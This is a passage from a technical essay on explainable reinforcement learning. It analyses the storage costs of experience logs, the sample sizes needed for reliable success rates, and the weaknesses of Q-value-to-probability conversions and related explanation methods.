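Cruz and colleagues say their record needs O(s × a × l × n) memory, so it grows at most in proportion to the product of the number of states, the number of actions per state, the average episode length and the number of episodes. They conclude that the method does not suit tasks with very many states or actions, or with continuous ones. For 300 episodes in the six rooms, assuming an average of five steps per episode, the product is 6 × 3 × 5 × 300 = 27,000.

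The published algorithm needs much less storage because it keeps only the two tables of counts from one episode to the next. It needs 2 × s × a counters, plus room for one episode. For the six rooms, that is 36 counters and a few list entries, however long training lasts.

If a program never cleared T_List, the list would become a full log with one entry per step, or l × n = 1,500 entries here. Each entry has to identify one of 18 pairs, which takes five bits, so the whole log fits in a kilobyte. Multiplying all four numbers would be right only if the program stored a complete table of states and actions at every step. The bound is therefore correct as an upper limit but much too high, and it obscures the fact that the count tables grow with the number of states, while a log grows with the amount of experience.

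A program can compute the counts from the log but cannot recover the log from the counts, so the choice between them determines which questions it can answer later:

| Question | What the program has to keep |
|---|---|
| How often has this action led to the goal? | Two counts per state and action |
| Where does this action usually lead? | One count per state, action and next state |
| How often has it worked lately? | A log of recent episodes |
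| When did it last go wrong, and what happened next? | A log of all episodes |
| What did the robot see at the time? | A log with the original images |
| Would the agent act differently without this experience? | A log with rewards and next states, for retraining |

Most "why" and "why not" answers like those Cruz and colleagues propose need only the first row. The clips, retrieved examples and influence tests described earlier need some form of log.

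### From a kilobyte to 12 gigabytes

The table below gives rough sizes for three tasks, with four bytes per counter:

| Task | Two count tables | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Six rooms, 300 episodes | 144 bytes | 1 kB |
| Frogger, 2,000 test games | 41 kB | 1.2 MB |
| Sorting task, one million images | 32 MB | 12 GB |

The Frogger agents have at most 1,296 (6⁴) different observations, because each of four directions can contain one of six things. With four moves, that makes 5,184 observation-move pairs. At an average of 288 steps per game, 2,000 games produce a log of 576,000 entries, and each entry's observation and move fit together in two bytes. The bound multiplies the number of pairs by the number of steps, which would give almost 3 billion entries.

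Sequeira and Gervasio use next-state counts for history analysis. A table with a cell for every combination of state, action and next state would have 6.7 million cells and take up 27 MB, much more than the log. Most of the cells would stay at zero, since 576,000 steps can fill at most 576,000 of them. A program can avoid this waste by storing only the combinations that have occurred.

In the sorting task, the robot's state is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. With one byte for each of a pixel's three colour values, an image takes 12,288 bytes, and a million images take about 12 GB uncompressed. A million images would cover roughly 56,000 faultless runs of 18 steps. Saving the images before and after every action separately, as a replay buffer may do, would double the space needed.

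The counts for these images still take little storage. The robot has four actions, so there are four million image-action pairs and eight million counters. The program could identify each image by a 16-byte code computed from its pixels, which adds 16 MB in total, and delete the image itself. It could not set aside a cell for every possible image, because the number of possible images has more than 29,000 digits.

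### What long records have cost in practice

Some of the largest records come from Soar, a general framework for building agents that reason, plan and learn. Nuxoll and Laird (2012) designed its episodic memory for agents that pursue many tasks over long periods. The memory takes snapshots of the agent's representation of the world. Soar's developers call each snapshot an episode, although it covers a single moment rather than a whole attempt at a task. As in Johnson's Debrief, the memory stores only what has changed since the previous snapshot. It also stores each distinct piece of information once, with the periods during which it was true.

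In *Algorithms for Scaling in a General Episodic Memory* (2012), Derbinsky, Li and Laird tested this memory on a robot-control agent that spent 12 hours exploring and then patrolling a building of 100 offices. At regular intervals, they timed a search for the last time the robot had been heading for a certain doorway. The standard version of the memory recorded 58 million snapshots. Before the 12 hours were over, its slowest searches took more than 50 milliseconds, the researchers' limit for an agent that has to react in real time.

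A revised version recorded almost 109 million snapshots in the same time, and its search times grew 3.6 times more slowly during exploration and 4.9 times more slowly on patrol. From this rate of growth, Derbinsky and colleagues estimated that it could record 694 million snapshots, or more than three days of operation, before reaching the 50-millisecond limit, though they did not run it for that long. A person waiting for an explanation would hardly notice such a short delay, so the limit matters mainly when the agent consults its memory to act.

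According to *Episodic Memory*, a chapter of the Soar manual, the program starts a search with the most recent candidate and stops when it finds a match. In the worst case, when nothing matches but every snapshot contains something relevant, it has to inspect all of them. The slowest question to answer could therefore be "Have you ever tried this?" when the answer is no. The chapter also warns that writing new entries occasionally becomes slow once the database has millions of rows, and that the program has no forgetting mechanism.

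Fan, Zhang and Han (2026), in *Event-Centric World Modeling with Memory-Augmented Retrieval for Embodied Decision-Making*, measured a smaller memory, which a simulated drone searches to avoid obstacles. Each entry contains a manoeuvre, a reliability score and 128 numbers that describe the situation. When the memory grew from 27,075 to 49,545 entries, its size rose from 13.63 to 24.95 MB and the time per search from 4.1 to 7.4 milliseconds. Both rose nearly in proportion to the number of entries. At that rate, a million entries would take up only about 500 MB, but each search would take about 150 milliseconds, far too long for the control loops of under 10 milliseconds that Fan and colleagues have in mind.

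Deleting entries saves time and space but means the agent can answer fewer questions. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) tested memories that let a robot answer questions such as where it put someone's keys. They used simulated household tasks and 20.5 hours of recordings from the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. A plain list of everything that had happened gave very accurate answers, but the computation needed per question increased sharply as histories got longer. Their system deletes details it classifies as irrelevant, which made its memory 45% smaller and reduced the computation per question by 35%. In the first round of questions, before users had told it what mattered to them, it did about half as well as the same system without forgetting.

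*Learning to Live* (2026) reports a much larger reduction. A robot recorded video in an office building for 24 hours, and a program reduced the video to time-stamped descriptions and 1,296 still images, an average of one every 67 seconds. The robot could then answer questions about the day, including one about a jacket its owner had not yet collected. Explaining the robot's own choices would require a denser record, since a robot that makes one decision per second makes about 67 between images.

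A program can also save space by not storing what it can predict. *MemoWM* (2026) calculates the cost of keeping a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next, together with whatever each episode still requires in addition. For N transitions, the average cost is

(size of the model + storage for all episodes) / N

The model's weights take 16 bits each, so a model with 10 million weights would take 20 MB. That is 20 kB per transition for a record of 1,000 transitions, which is more than an uncompressed image from the sorting task, and 20 bytes per transition for a record of a million. The method therefore saves space only for long records. It can also make explanations less reliable, because if the program leaves out details that the model predicted wrongly, the reconstructed scene will show the model's prediction instead of what the robot saw.

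### Smaller replay buffers

In *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations*, Sullivan and Longo (2023) looked for the smallest replay buffer an agent can learn from. They trained agents on 23 simulations, mostly Atari games, for 200 episodes at a time. For most games, they started with a buffer of a million transitions, a common default, and reduced it step by step to 500. At each size, they recorded the rewards and used SHAP to draw heatmaps of the parts of the image that affected the agent's choice.

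They report that the buffer could shrink by more than 40% in 18 of the 23 simulations. A buffer of 500 transitions was enough for Asterix and James Bond, and 1,000 was enough for Breakout and Space Invaders. Freeway, Seaquest and CartPole needed the full buffer, and two other games were too hard for the agents at any buffer size. The saving can be large, because each transition in the image-based games contains 20 grey images of 80 by 80 pixels. Stored separately, these take 128 kB, so a million transitions take 128 GB and a thousand take 128 MB.

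For five of the 18 simulations, however, the reduction was from a million transitions to 500,000. An agent can fill a buffer of 500,000 in 200 episodes only if its episodes average at least 2,500 steps. If they were shorter, both buffers held everything the agent had experienced, and the reduction made no difference. Sullivan and Longo also relied on the heatmaps less than their paper's title suggests. They compared buffer sizes by the agents' rewards, although the heatmap in the Space Invaders example indicated that an agent with only 1,000 transitions had learned where the enemies were.

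That result concerns what an agent needs for learning. For explanation, even a buffer that kept all 200 episodes would contain too few to estimate a single success rate with much precision.

### How many attempts a percentage needs

Suppose an action leads to success 70% of the time, and a program should report a figure within five percentage points of that in 95% of cases. If p is the true success rate and the program has n independent attempts to go by, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the program needs

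n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05² = 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025 ≈ 320

At that rate, all 18 pairs in the six rooms would need about 5,800 attempts. An episode usually includes attempts at several pairs, so 2,000 episodes might be enough if the robot spread its attempts evenly, but Cruz and colleagues trained each robot for 300 episodes.

The margin of error widens quickly with fewer attempts. A robot that has made 50 choices in room 0, split evenly among the three actions, has about 17 attempts at each. For a true rate of 70%, the margin is 22 points, about as large as the gap between the 48.09% and 70.46% that Cruz and colleagues measured for the two doors after 50 episodes. Their figures are steadier because they are averages over 20 robots, but a user gets an explanation from only one robot.

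A why-not answer needs more evidence because it compares two uncertain rates. If one action succeeds 70% of the time and another 65%, the program needs about 670 attempts at each to measure the difference to within five percentage points. An action that has never succeeded is easier to judge, but a handful of attempts is still not enough. If its true success rate were 16%, it would still fail 17 times in a row about one time in 20.

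The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, so the count T_t can overstate the evidence when they are not. If a robot stays in a room four times during each episode, 320 stays share only 80 outcomes, and the margin is 10 points instead of five. The drone's memory is a more extreme case. Fan and colleagues generated its first 27,075 entries from 50 simulated flights, each up to 1,000 steps long, and kept only the flights that reached the goal. The memory therefore began with thousands of examples of what to do but at most 50 independent outcomes. Because all of those outcomes were successes, they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

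In Frogger, the agent appears to have enough experience per action on average, but it has little in rare states. The well-tuned agent met 348 states, or 1,392 state-action pairs, and its test games alone supply 576,000 steps, more than 400 per pair. The eight infrequent states had at most 150 visits each, so each action in them has fewer than 40 attempts on average. With that few attempts, a 70% success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points or more. History analysis picks out rare states as worth showing, so users are likely to ask about the situations with the least evidence.

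The number of states also grows much faster than the number of details the agent can see. If the frog could also see diagonally, it would see in eight directions and have up to 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible observations. The number of possible paths grows even faster. With four moves available at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves. Counting by state and action helps because every path through a state adds to the same counts. An explanation based on the success rate of a whole route cannot pool evidence this way.

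The four million pairs of the sorting task would require about 1.3 billion attempts. At one action per second, this would take the robot 41 years, even if it tried every pair equally often and kept seeing the same million images.

### States that never recur

In practice, images rarely repeat exactly. The objects in the sorting task start at random positions, so a new run is unlikely to produce an image that exactly matches an old one. With a real camera, even two pictures of the same motionless scene can differ. If noise changed one in a thousand colour values, two pictures would match in all 12,288 values about once in 220,000 comparisons.

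States described by a few measurements have the same problem. The mountain car's position and velocity are continuous, so in theory the chance of drawing exactly the same values twice is zero. A computer rounds them, so repeats are possible but rare. With six decimal places, there are 1.8 million positions and 140,000 velocities, or about 250 billion combinations. A million visits drawn uniformly at random from these combinations would include only about two repeats.

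T_t would then be 1 for almost every pair in the record and 0 for every other pair. Each action would get a P_s of 100% if its episode succeeded and 0% if it failed. When someone asks about the robot's present action, the program will usually find no entry. Cruz and colleagues are therefore right that their method does not suit continuous states, but the main reason is that counts of 0 or 1 don't show the chance of success. Memory matters less, since a computer could easily hold a few million such counters.

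Exact matches occur in some image-based tasks, such as the Atari games without randomness on which Blundell and colleagues tested their agent. Results from such games can make exact counting look more practical than it would be on a physical robot.

A log is still useful when states never recur. If a user asks what happened to the red cube this morning, one entry is enough, even if the agent had never been in that exact state before. Only explanations that cite a rate or a tendency need repeated experience.

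### Different situations with the same observation

When an agent cannot observe everything that matters, its record may have plenty of entries for a state that describe different situations. Suppose a robot sees a coloured light at the entrance to a corridor, and the colour shows which way to turn at the far end. If the robot's state is only what it sees now, every visit to the junction looks the same. If the two colours are equally common, both turns will have a success rate of 50%, although on any given visit one is certain to succeed and the other to fail.

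More experience does not help. After 10,000 attempts, the margin of error is one percentage point, but the estimate is still an average over both colours. The robot would report, with good statistical support, that left and right are equally likely to work.

Cruz and colleagues mention partial observation as one reason for adding random moves to the noisy version of the six rooms. Random moves are a reasonable substitute for a hidden cause that varies at random. But a coloured light is information that the robot saw and failed to keep, and an explanation that attributes the outcome to chance would hide that failure.

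The obvious remedy is to include earlier observations in the state, but this leaves even less evidence for each state. If the state consisted of the frog's last three observations, there could be up to 1,296³ states, or about 2.2 billion. Even the 348 observations that the well-tuned agent met could form about 42 million sequences of three. Many of these could never occur in the game, but those that do would still divide the same experience into much smaller portions. Adding only the colour of the light would double the number of states, but the designer would have to know beforehand that the light matters.

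### If disk space were free

Storage is cheap, so size alone is often not a reason for a robot to discard data. The 1.3 billion images from 41 years of sorting would take up 16 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive. A full record also allows for questions that nobody has thought of yet. *Learning to Live* makes this point about robots that share a building with people, since these robots gather experience before they know what anyone will ask. A program that has kept the images can later decide which of them to treat as the same state, whereas a table of counts fixes that decision when training starts.

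According to Sullivan and Longo, Agent57, an Atari-playing agent from DeepMind, used 80 billion frames of experience. Stored as grey images of 80 by 80 pixels, these would need about 500 TB. For a game, a program could store only the starting conditions and the moves, then replay them in the simulator to recreate the images. At five bits per move, even one move for every frame would need only 50 GB. A physical robot cannot replay its past in this way. Keeping everything can also make the answers worse, because a larger memory contains more wrong entries that could be retrieved. In Bärmann and colleagues' tests on real recordings, the systems that never forgot anything did substantially worse in the second round of questions than in the first.

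Unlimited storage would not increase the number of recorded attempts. Even if the mountain car's log contained every state to full precision, nearly every success rate would still be 0% or 100% because it would be based on one visit. To give a meaningful rate, a program has to draw on experience from similar states, either by learning an estimate that carries over between states or by counting several states as one.

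## Estimating success without keeping a record

Cruz and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate the chance of success without storing episodes or keeping the counts T_s and T_t. One learns it alongside the Q-values, and the other uses the Q-value conversion mentioned earlier.

### A success flag in place of the reward

The learned method adds a second table with one number, P(s, a), for each state and action. After every step, the program corrects this number much as SARSA corrects a Q-value:

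P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

The success flag φ is 1 on the step that completes the task and 0 on every other step. When the episode ends, there is no next action, so P(s′, a′) is 0. Unlike SARSA, the rule uses the flag instead of the reward and has no discount factor.

These two changes make the estimate a probability. SARSA learns the average total reward that follows an action, given how the agent currently behaves. If the flag is the only "reward" and nothing is discounted, the total is 1 for an episode that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, so the average is the share of episodes that succeed. Suppose a door leads to the table on 70% of attempts and out of the level on the rest. The average correction is then α(0.7 − P), which moves the estimate P towards 0.7. The estimate for each earlier door moves towards the average of the estimates that follow it. Penalties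 for slow progress and bonuses for partial progress have no direct effect because they are not part of the flag.

With α fixed at 0.3, the estimate depends mostly on recent results: for a door that ends the episode, the last ten attempts carry 97% of the weight. The estimate therefore keeps fluctuating however long training lasts. If the door's true success rate is 70%, the standard error stays at about 19 percentage points, roughly that of a simple average of six attempts. Averaging over 20 robots, as Cruz and colleagues did, reduces the error to about 4 points. A learning rate of 0.02 would reduce one robot's error to about 5 points, but it would then take some 170 attempts to remove 97% of the error in an outdated estimate.

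The learned method also handles why-not questions better in one respect. In the earlier example of two doors onto the same corridor, the counts gave the neglected left door only 31%. With the learned method, each trip through the left door moves that door's estimate towards the current estimate for the corridor, which the robot keeps updating whichever door it uses. Ten late trips through the left door would bring its estimate to about 93%. If the robot never goes left again, the old estimate stays in the table.

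Unlike the counts, the learned estimates for early steps are as slow as Q-values to reflect a later success. The estimate for the first door is still 0 after the robot reaches the table for the first time, and rises to only 2.7% on the third run along the same route.

The table needs one number per state and action, compared with two for the counts, so it saves only a modest amount of storage. A neural network could also replace the table and give estimates for images the robot has never seen, which is potentially a larger benefit. Cruz and colleagues suggest this but tested only the table.

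### Turning distance into a percentage

Q-value conversion needs no second table. Its derivation assumes a robot that is certain to reach a goal with a reward of R. If n steps remain after the present one, discounting gives Q ≈ Rγⁿ, which can be solved for the distance:

n ≈ log_γ(Q/R)

With γ at 0.9, a Q-value of 0.81 and a reward of 1, the distance is two steps. Cruz and colleagues then divide n by 2 log_γ 10 and add 1. Since log_γ(Q/R) divided by log_γ 10 equals log₁₀(Q/R), the result is

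P = (1 − σ) [ ½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1 ]

where σ is the level of noise in the robot's moves, 0.1 in the noisy version of the six rooms and 0 in the other. The program replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. No rule of probability leads from n to P. Cruz and colleagues chose the scaling so that the curve would resemble those of the other two methods.

For an action that is certain to succeed, the formula subtracts a fixed amount for every remaining step. The amount depends on the discount factor, which no longer appears in the formula but still affects the Q-value:

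| Discount factor | Subtracted per step | Result with 10 steps left | Result is 0% from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 points | 98% | 459 steps |
| 0.95 | 1.1 points | 89% | 90 steps |
| 0.9 | 2.3 points | 77% | 44 steps |
| 0.8 | 4.8 points | 52% | 21 steps |

The correct answer is 100% in every case. An engineer who changes the discount factor to improve learning would also change the robot's stated chance of success, even if the robot's behavior did not change.

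The formula also treats a Q-value lowered by risk as if distance had lowered it. A door that leads straight to the goal half the time, and otherwise ends the episode without reward, has a Q-value of R/2. The formula gives it an 85% chance of success. A completely safe route with six or seven steps left has nearly the same Q-value, so no formula that uses only the Q-value, R and σ can give the correct probability for both.

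Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved a related result in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* about the future states an agent expects. In their example, a short chain of choices contains two routes that both have a value of 2. That value doesn't show which route the agent expects to take, so they conclude that a program has to collect this information during training.

The formula also fails for negative Q-values, because they have no logarithm. In the simple case described earlier, where the Q-value is 2P − 1, it is negative whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Extra penalties can make it negative for good actions too. In the 2019 grid, the best action in state 0 had succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, but its Q-value was −0.181. The formula can't give an estimate for this action, and if the program put in 0% instead, the robot would tell the user that its best move had no chance of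 success.

The noise term is also questionable. Noise already lowers the Q-value because the robot sometimes ends up in the wrong room, and multiplying by 1 − σ lowers the result again. The calculation requires knowing σ, which Cruz and colleagues acknowledge may vary from state to state in the real world.

### Agreement with the recorded figures

Cruz and colleagues compared both estimates with the counts for the three actions in room 0, over 300 episodes. As a control, they added 20% random noise to the count-based figures. They published mean squared errors, whose square roots give the typical difference in percentage points:

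| Method | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no noise in moves | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Conversion, no noise in moves | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Control, no noise in moves | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Learned, noisy moves | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Conversion, noisy moves | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Control, noisy moves | 16 | 13 | 15 |

The conversion came closest to the counts in all six cases. The learned estimate beat the control in five, but for going right with noisy moves its mean squared error was 0.0171, slightly worse than the control's 0.0166. The conversion and the learned estimate both correlated strongly with the counts, and the control correlated much less.

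The correlations are weak evidence because all three methods produce curves that start near zero, rise as the robots learn and then level off, and almost any two curves of this shape correlate strongly. The control varies randomly between episodes, which lowers its correlation with any smooth curve. The conversion also had an advantage because its scaling was chosen to match the other curves.

A more basic problem is that the counts lag behind the robot's learning, so while it is improving, an accurate estimate of its present chance of success should differ from them. Suppose a robot moves without noise, and its Q-values in each room on the route have settled at about 0.8 for the correct move and −1 for the exit. The softmax rule then picks the correct move e^(1.8/0.25), or about 1,300, times as often as the exit. With two such rooms on the route, the robot reaches the table in more than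 99% of episodes. All three methods gave roughly 90% after 300 episodes, so if the robots had learned this much by then, the estimates were about ten points too low.

In the noisy version, the learned estimates ended slightly above the counts. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the missing discount factor, which makes the agent give more weight to future reward. But the counts are not discounted either, since a success adds 1 to T_s however many steps away it is. More likely, the early failures still lower the counts but have almost no effect on the learned estimates. Part of the learned method's measured error may therefore be an improvement on the counts. The conversion may have come closer to the counts partly by coincidence, because discounting lowers its figures by about as much as early failures lower the counts.

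A better test would be to stop training at, say, episode 50, make the robot take each action from room 0 a thousand times, and count how often it then reaches the table. This takes little compute in a simulator and would show how accurately each method estimates the robot's chance of success at that point in training.

The figures for room 1 in the noisy version show how the methods handle an action the robot avoids:

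| Action in room 1 | Counts | Learned | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, towards the table | 86.91% | 93.75% | 85.93% |
| Left, out of the level | 4.76% | 14.60% | 22.67% |

For the left door, the learned estimate is about three times the recorded rate, and the conversion is nearly five times that rate. A user would still learn that going right is much better, but would think that going left works more than one time in five.

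The published Q-value for the left door, 0.1202, is puzzling. An action that succeeds about 5% of the time and otherwise usually earns −1 should have a value near −0.9, which the conversion formula cannot turn into a probability. Applying the formula to 0.1202 gives 48.6%, not 22.67%. The lower figure is probably an average of 20 separate conversions, including zeros for robots whose Q-values were negative.

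### A sorting robot with nothing to compare

For the robot arm that sorts six objects from camera images, Cruz and colleagues tried only the conversion. They considered a table of counts impossible for this task and did not train a second network to learn the chance of success. After 300 episodes, the conversion gave a 59% chance of sorting all the objects if the arm first grabbed one, and 38% if it first moved left. These figures are averages over ten robots, smoothed over neighbouring episodes. Cruz and colleagues did not compare them with how often the robots finished the task.

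These success estimates may be unreliable because, according to the paper, the network produces its four Q-values through a softmax function, which makes them positive and forces them to add up to 1. These values can rank the actions, but they don't estimate future reward. A network that has learned nothing might give each action 0.25, which the formula would turn into a 46% chance of success, since the total reward for a perfect run is 3. The published values for grabbing an object did range from about 0.25 to 0.45 during training.

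Ordinary Q-values would also mislead here, because the robot earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects. A robot that sorts one object every three steps and never makes a mistake has a Q-value of about 1.12 for its first action, which the formula converts to a 79% chance of success. A robot that sorts two objects at the same rate and then moves its empty arm back and forth forever has a Q-value of about 0.55, which the formula converts to a 63% chance, even though this robot never finishes the task.

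Some published percentages do not follow from the formula at all. In their later user survey, Cruz and colleagues showed people pairs of Q-values and percentages from both tasks. The last column applies the formula without noise, with R at 1 for the rooms and 3 for the arm:

| Action | Q-value | Published | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, right | 0.621 | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Rooms, left | 0.744 | 95.8% | 93.6% |
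| Arm, grab | 0.465 | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Arm, right | 0.237 | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Arm, left | 0.161 | 38.4% | 36.5% |

The survey used figures from both the counts and the conversion, which may explain the 95.8%, although the earlier paper attributes the same pair of numbers to the conversion. The 55.1% looks like a mistake. For a Q-value of 0.237, the formula subtracts exactly that amount from 100%, so someone may have left out the subtraction.

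### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no final success. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) applies the conversion to the video game Space Invaders, in which the agent shoots at rows of alien ships. The paper redefines R as the largest reward the agent can get in a single step.

After 50 million training steps, the Q-values at the start of the game lay between 6.85 and 7.15, and the published chances of success between 67.8% and 68.8%. These percentages fit an R of 30, the reward for a ship in the top row. But a bonus ship worth 200 points sometimes crosses the screen, and with an R of 200 the same Q-values would give about 27%. What event the 68% refers to is also unclear, since all nine agents had learned to destroy the whole swarm. Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between actions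 may be too small to answer why-not questions, and suggest that the agent can recover from any first move.

Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, dealt with negative Q-values. They trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox in a square 40 metres wide. In one version, each episode ended when the drone found the mailbox or after 150 steps. In the other, a new mailbox appeared each time. Before applying the conversion, they rescaled the Q-values in each state:

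Q_norm = (Q − Q_min)(R − b) / (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values observed for any action in that state, and b is a small constant. The conversion then divides Q_norm by R, which removes R almost entirely and leaves the action's position between those two values. An action at the top of the range always gets an estimate near 100%, one in the middle gets 85%, and one a tenth of the way up gets 50%.

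For a spot near the bottom-right corner, the drone could report a 97% chance of success for moving left and 88% for moving right. Schroeter and colleagues attribute these high figures partly to the simplicity of the task. But even in the hardest task, the rescaling would give any value in the upper half of the range at least 85%. They concede that an agent could fail to learn and still report a high chance of success.

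The learned method adapts to endless tasks more easily. A designer could define success as finding a mailbox within the next 50 steps, add the number of remaining steps to the state, and set the flag to 1 if the drone finds one in time. The percentage would then refer to an event that a user could check.

### Learning what the agent expects

A single percentage doesn't show what the agent expects to happen. Yau and colleagues address this with a belief map, a table that the program learns alongside the Q-values. For every state and action, it contains the expected number of future visits to every other state and action, discounted the same way as rewards.

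In the six rooms, a perfectly trained robot's map for the left door of room 0 has a 1 for that door, 0.9 for the right door of room 1, and 0.81 for the door from room 3 to the table. Multiplying each entry by its reward (0, 0 and 1) and adding the results gives 0.81, the Q-value of the left door. The right door of room 0 has the same Q-value, but its map has entries for rooms 2 and 4 instead. Yau and colleagues proved that maps and Q-values stored in tables stay consistent in this way throughout training if both start at zero.

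One of their test tasks was blackjack, without discounting and with separate final states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust, so the map's entry for winning is the agent's estimated chance of winning if it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. One agent, trained on a small and unchanging set of stored transitions, stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that this was because it estimated a higher chance of going bust than a well-trained agent did. Simulating future games would not have revealed this, because a simulation shows what will happen, not what the agent has learned to expect.

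The method needs a separate map for each pair of state and action. The six rooms have 18 pairs and need 18 × 18 = 324 numbers, but Frogger has 5,184 pairs and would need almost 27 million. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but this loses the guarantee of consistency. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small tasks that are easy to picture.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, need fewer numbers because they keep one estimate for each source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs. They call the networks that learn these estimates influence predictors. Each one trains on the agent's own transitions but receives reward from only one source, with any minus sign removed. It learns towards

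U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

where r is the reward from that source. To answer a why-not question, the program simulates the agent's route and the one the user proposed. It averages each predictor's output along both routes and reports the differences, for instance that the user's route passes closer to the stairs.

For a danger such as stairs, U measures how near the robot is to falling, not how likely it is to fall. The formula always uses the next action that leads most strongly towards the reward, so the predictor for the stairs is calculated as if falling down them were the goal. A robot that passes the stairs every day with no chance of falling would get the same score as one that falls easily. The predictors in the first experiment also used a discount factor of 0.5, whereas the agent used 0.99. A reward of 1 received on the tenth step therefore contributes about 0.91 to the agent's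 estimate but only 0.002 to the predictor's.

As a check, Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted the predictors for dangers from those for goals and compared the resulting action with the agent's. The two agreed 72% of the time, and 83% of the time when at least one influence was above a threshold. Overall, in 28% of cases, the explanation draws on estimates that would have led to a different action.

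In one study, 81 people predicted which way the agent would go. Eighteen of the 21 who saw these explanations got both scored predictions right, compared with 14 of 21 who saw average Q-values, 12 of 19 who saw a map of values and 11 of 20 who saw no explanation. Only the difference from the group that saw no explanation was statistically significant.

### Generating the situation the agent expected

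A user who knows what the agent should have done may want to know what situation would have led it to do so. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate a picture of such a situation. Their agent already has a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They add a reverse world model, trained on the same transitions in the opposite order, which predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action.

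Suppose a robot walks past a cup that the user expected it to pick up. The forward model predicts the state after picking up the cup, and the reverse model works back from there to a state in which the robot would have picked it up. If a picture of that earlier state shows the cup on the table, but the real cup is on the floor, the user can infer that the cup's position matters and move it.

The reverse model learns which states came before an action, and these may include states in which the agent took the action by chance while exploring. A program could check a generated state by giving it to the agent and seeing whether the agent picks up the cup, much as Johnson's Debrief reran a decision.

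Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people. Each participant watched agents fail to make coffee in a simple game world after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and had to identify the change from 16 options. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and snapshots of it. The hardest change to identify was the removal of an object the recipe did not need, which 27% of the first group and 3% of the second got right.

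The effect is large, but the task suited the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging world, so the generated pictures mostly showed how that world had looked before the change. A stored image of the same place from training might have helped just as much, but the study did not test this. The models also predict reliably only what training covered, so a picture of an unfamiliar situation could be wrong.

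### No event to point to

None of these substitutes keeps a record of specific past events. A learned estimate of 70% doesn't show when the robot last failed at this door. It also omits the number of attempts, which T_t recorded. A belief map lists states the agent expects, some of which it may never have reached from its current state, and a reverse world model can generate a convincing image of a room that never looked that way.

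This matters most after an accident. An investigator can check a log entry against camera footage or a witness's account, but can test a learned estimate only by running the robot again, and further training may have changed the robot by then.

With a table, the program could recover some of this information by storing, next to each learned estimate, the number of attempts and the latest episode in which the action ended in failure. For the six rooms, that adds 36 whole numbers, and the robot could then say, "This usually works, but it failed in episode 212." A neural network has no cell for each state in which to store these numbers, so the program would first have to decide which states to group together.

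## Grouping and summarising long histories

When a program has too little evidence about individual states, it can record larger units. It can count successes for a whole stage of a task, treat similar states as one, or summarise an hour of sensor readings in a sentence. Each entry then covers more experience, but the program can no longer distinguish the cases it has merged unless it also keeps the original log.

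### A mission in three stages

Muñoz and colleagues divided their spaceship's journey across 100 squares into three stages. The ship had to escape from the corner with the black holes, collect a shield, and then enter a wormhole that led home. Entering the wormhole without the shield destroyed the ship. They trained the stages separately, for 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 episodes, and calculated a separate table of P_s for each.

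The ship can therefore explain a move by its effect on the current stage. In one corner square, it avoided going left because that gave it a 25% chance of escaping the black holes, compared with 60% for going down. In the third stage, diagonally below the wormhole, it went up because that gave it an 80% chance of getting home, compared with 30% for going left.

Dividing the mission helps the program gather evidence. If each of the three stages succeeds once in ten attempts early in training, a ship that always flies the whole mission will get home about once in a thousand attempts, so almost every entry in its table will be near 0%. A ship that practises the stages separately will succeed once in ten attempts at each. Dividing the mission takes more storage, though. Three tables of 400 square-move pairs have 1,200 entries, whereas one table for the whole mission would need 800 to cover each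 square with and without the shield.

For questions about the whole mission, Muñoz and colleagues averaged the three tables, but the result is not the probability of any event. For example, the move into the wormhole from the square below it always succeeds in the third stage, when the ship has the shield, and always fails in the second, when it doesn't. In the first stage the ship never reaches that square, because the only way out of the corner ends the stage. If the program enters zero for an untried move, the average is 33%, although the right answer is 100% with the shield and 0% without it.

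Muñoz and colleagues consider it reasonable that no move scores 100% in the averaged table, because no single move guarantees a return. But with untried moves counted as zero, no move outside the corner could score above 67% anyway, and entering the wormhole with the shield does guarantee a return. An average can also be far too high. If the three stages succeed 90%, 90% and 30% of the time, the average is 70%, but the mission can succeed at most 30% of the time.

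### When the stages can be multiplied

If a mission requires two stages, its chance of success is

P(both succeed) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given that the first did)

The second figure has to be the second stage's chance of success once the first stage has succeeded. The spaceship meets this condition because each stage ends in one particular square, where the next one starts, and nothing else about the ship's past matters. Multiplying the stages' success rates of 90%, 90% and 30% therefore gives the mission a 24% chance of success.

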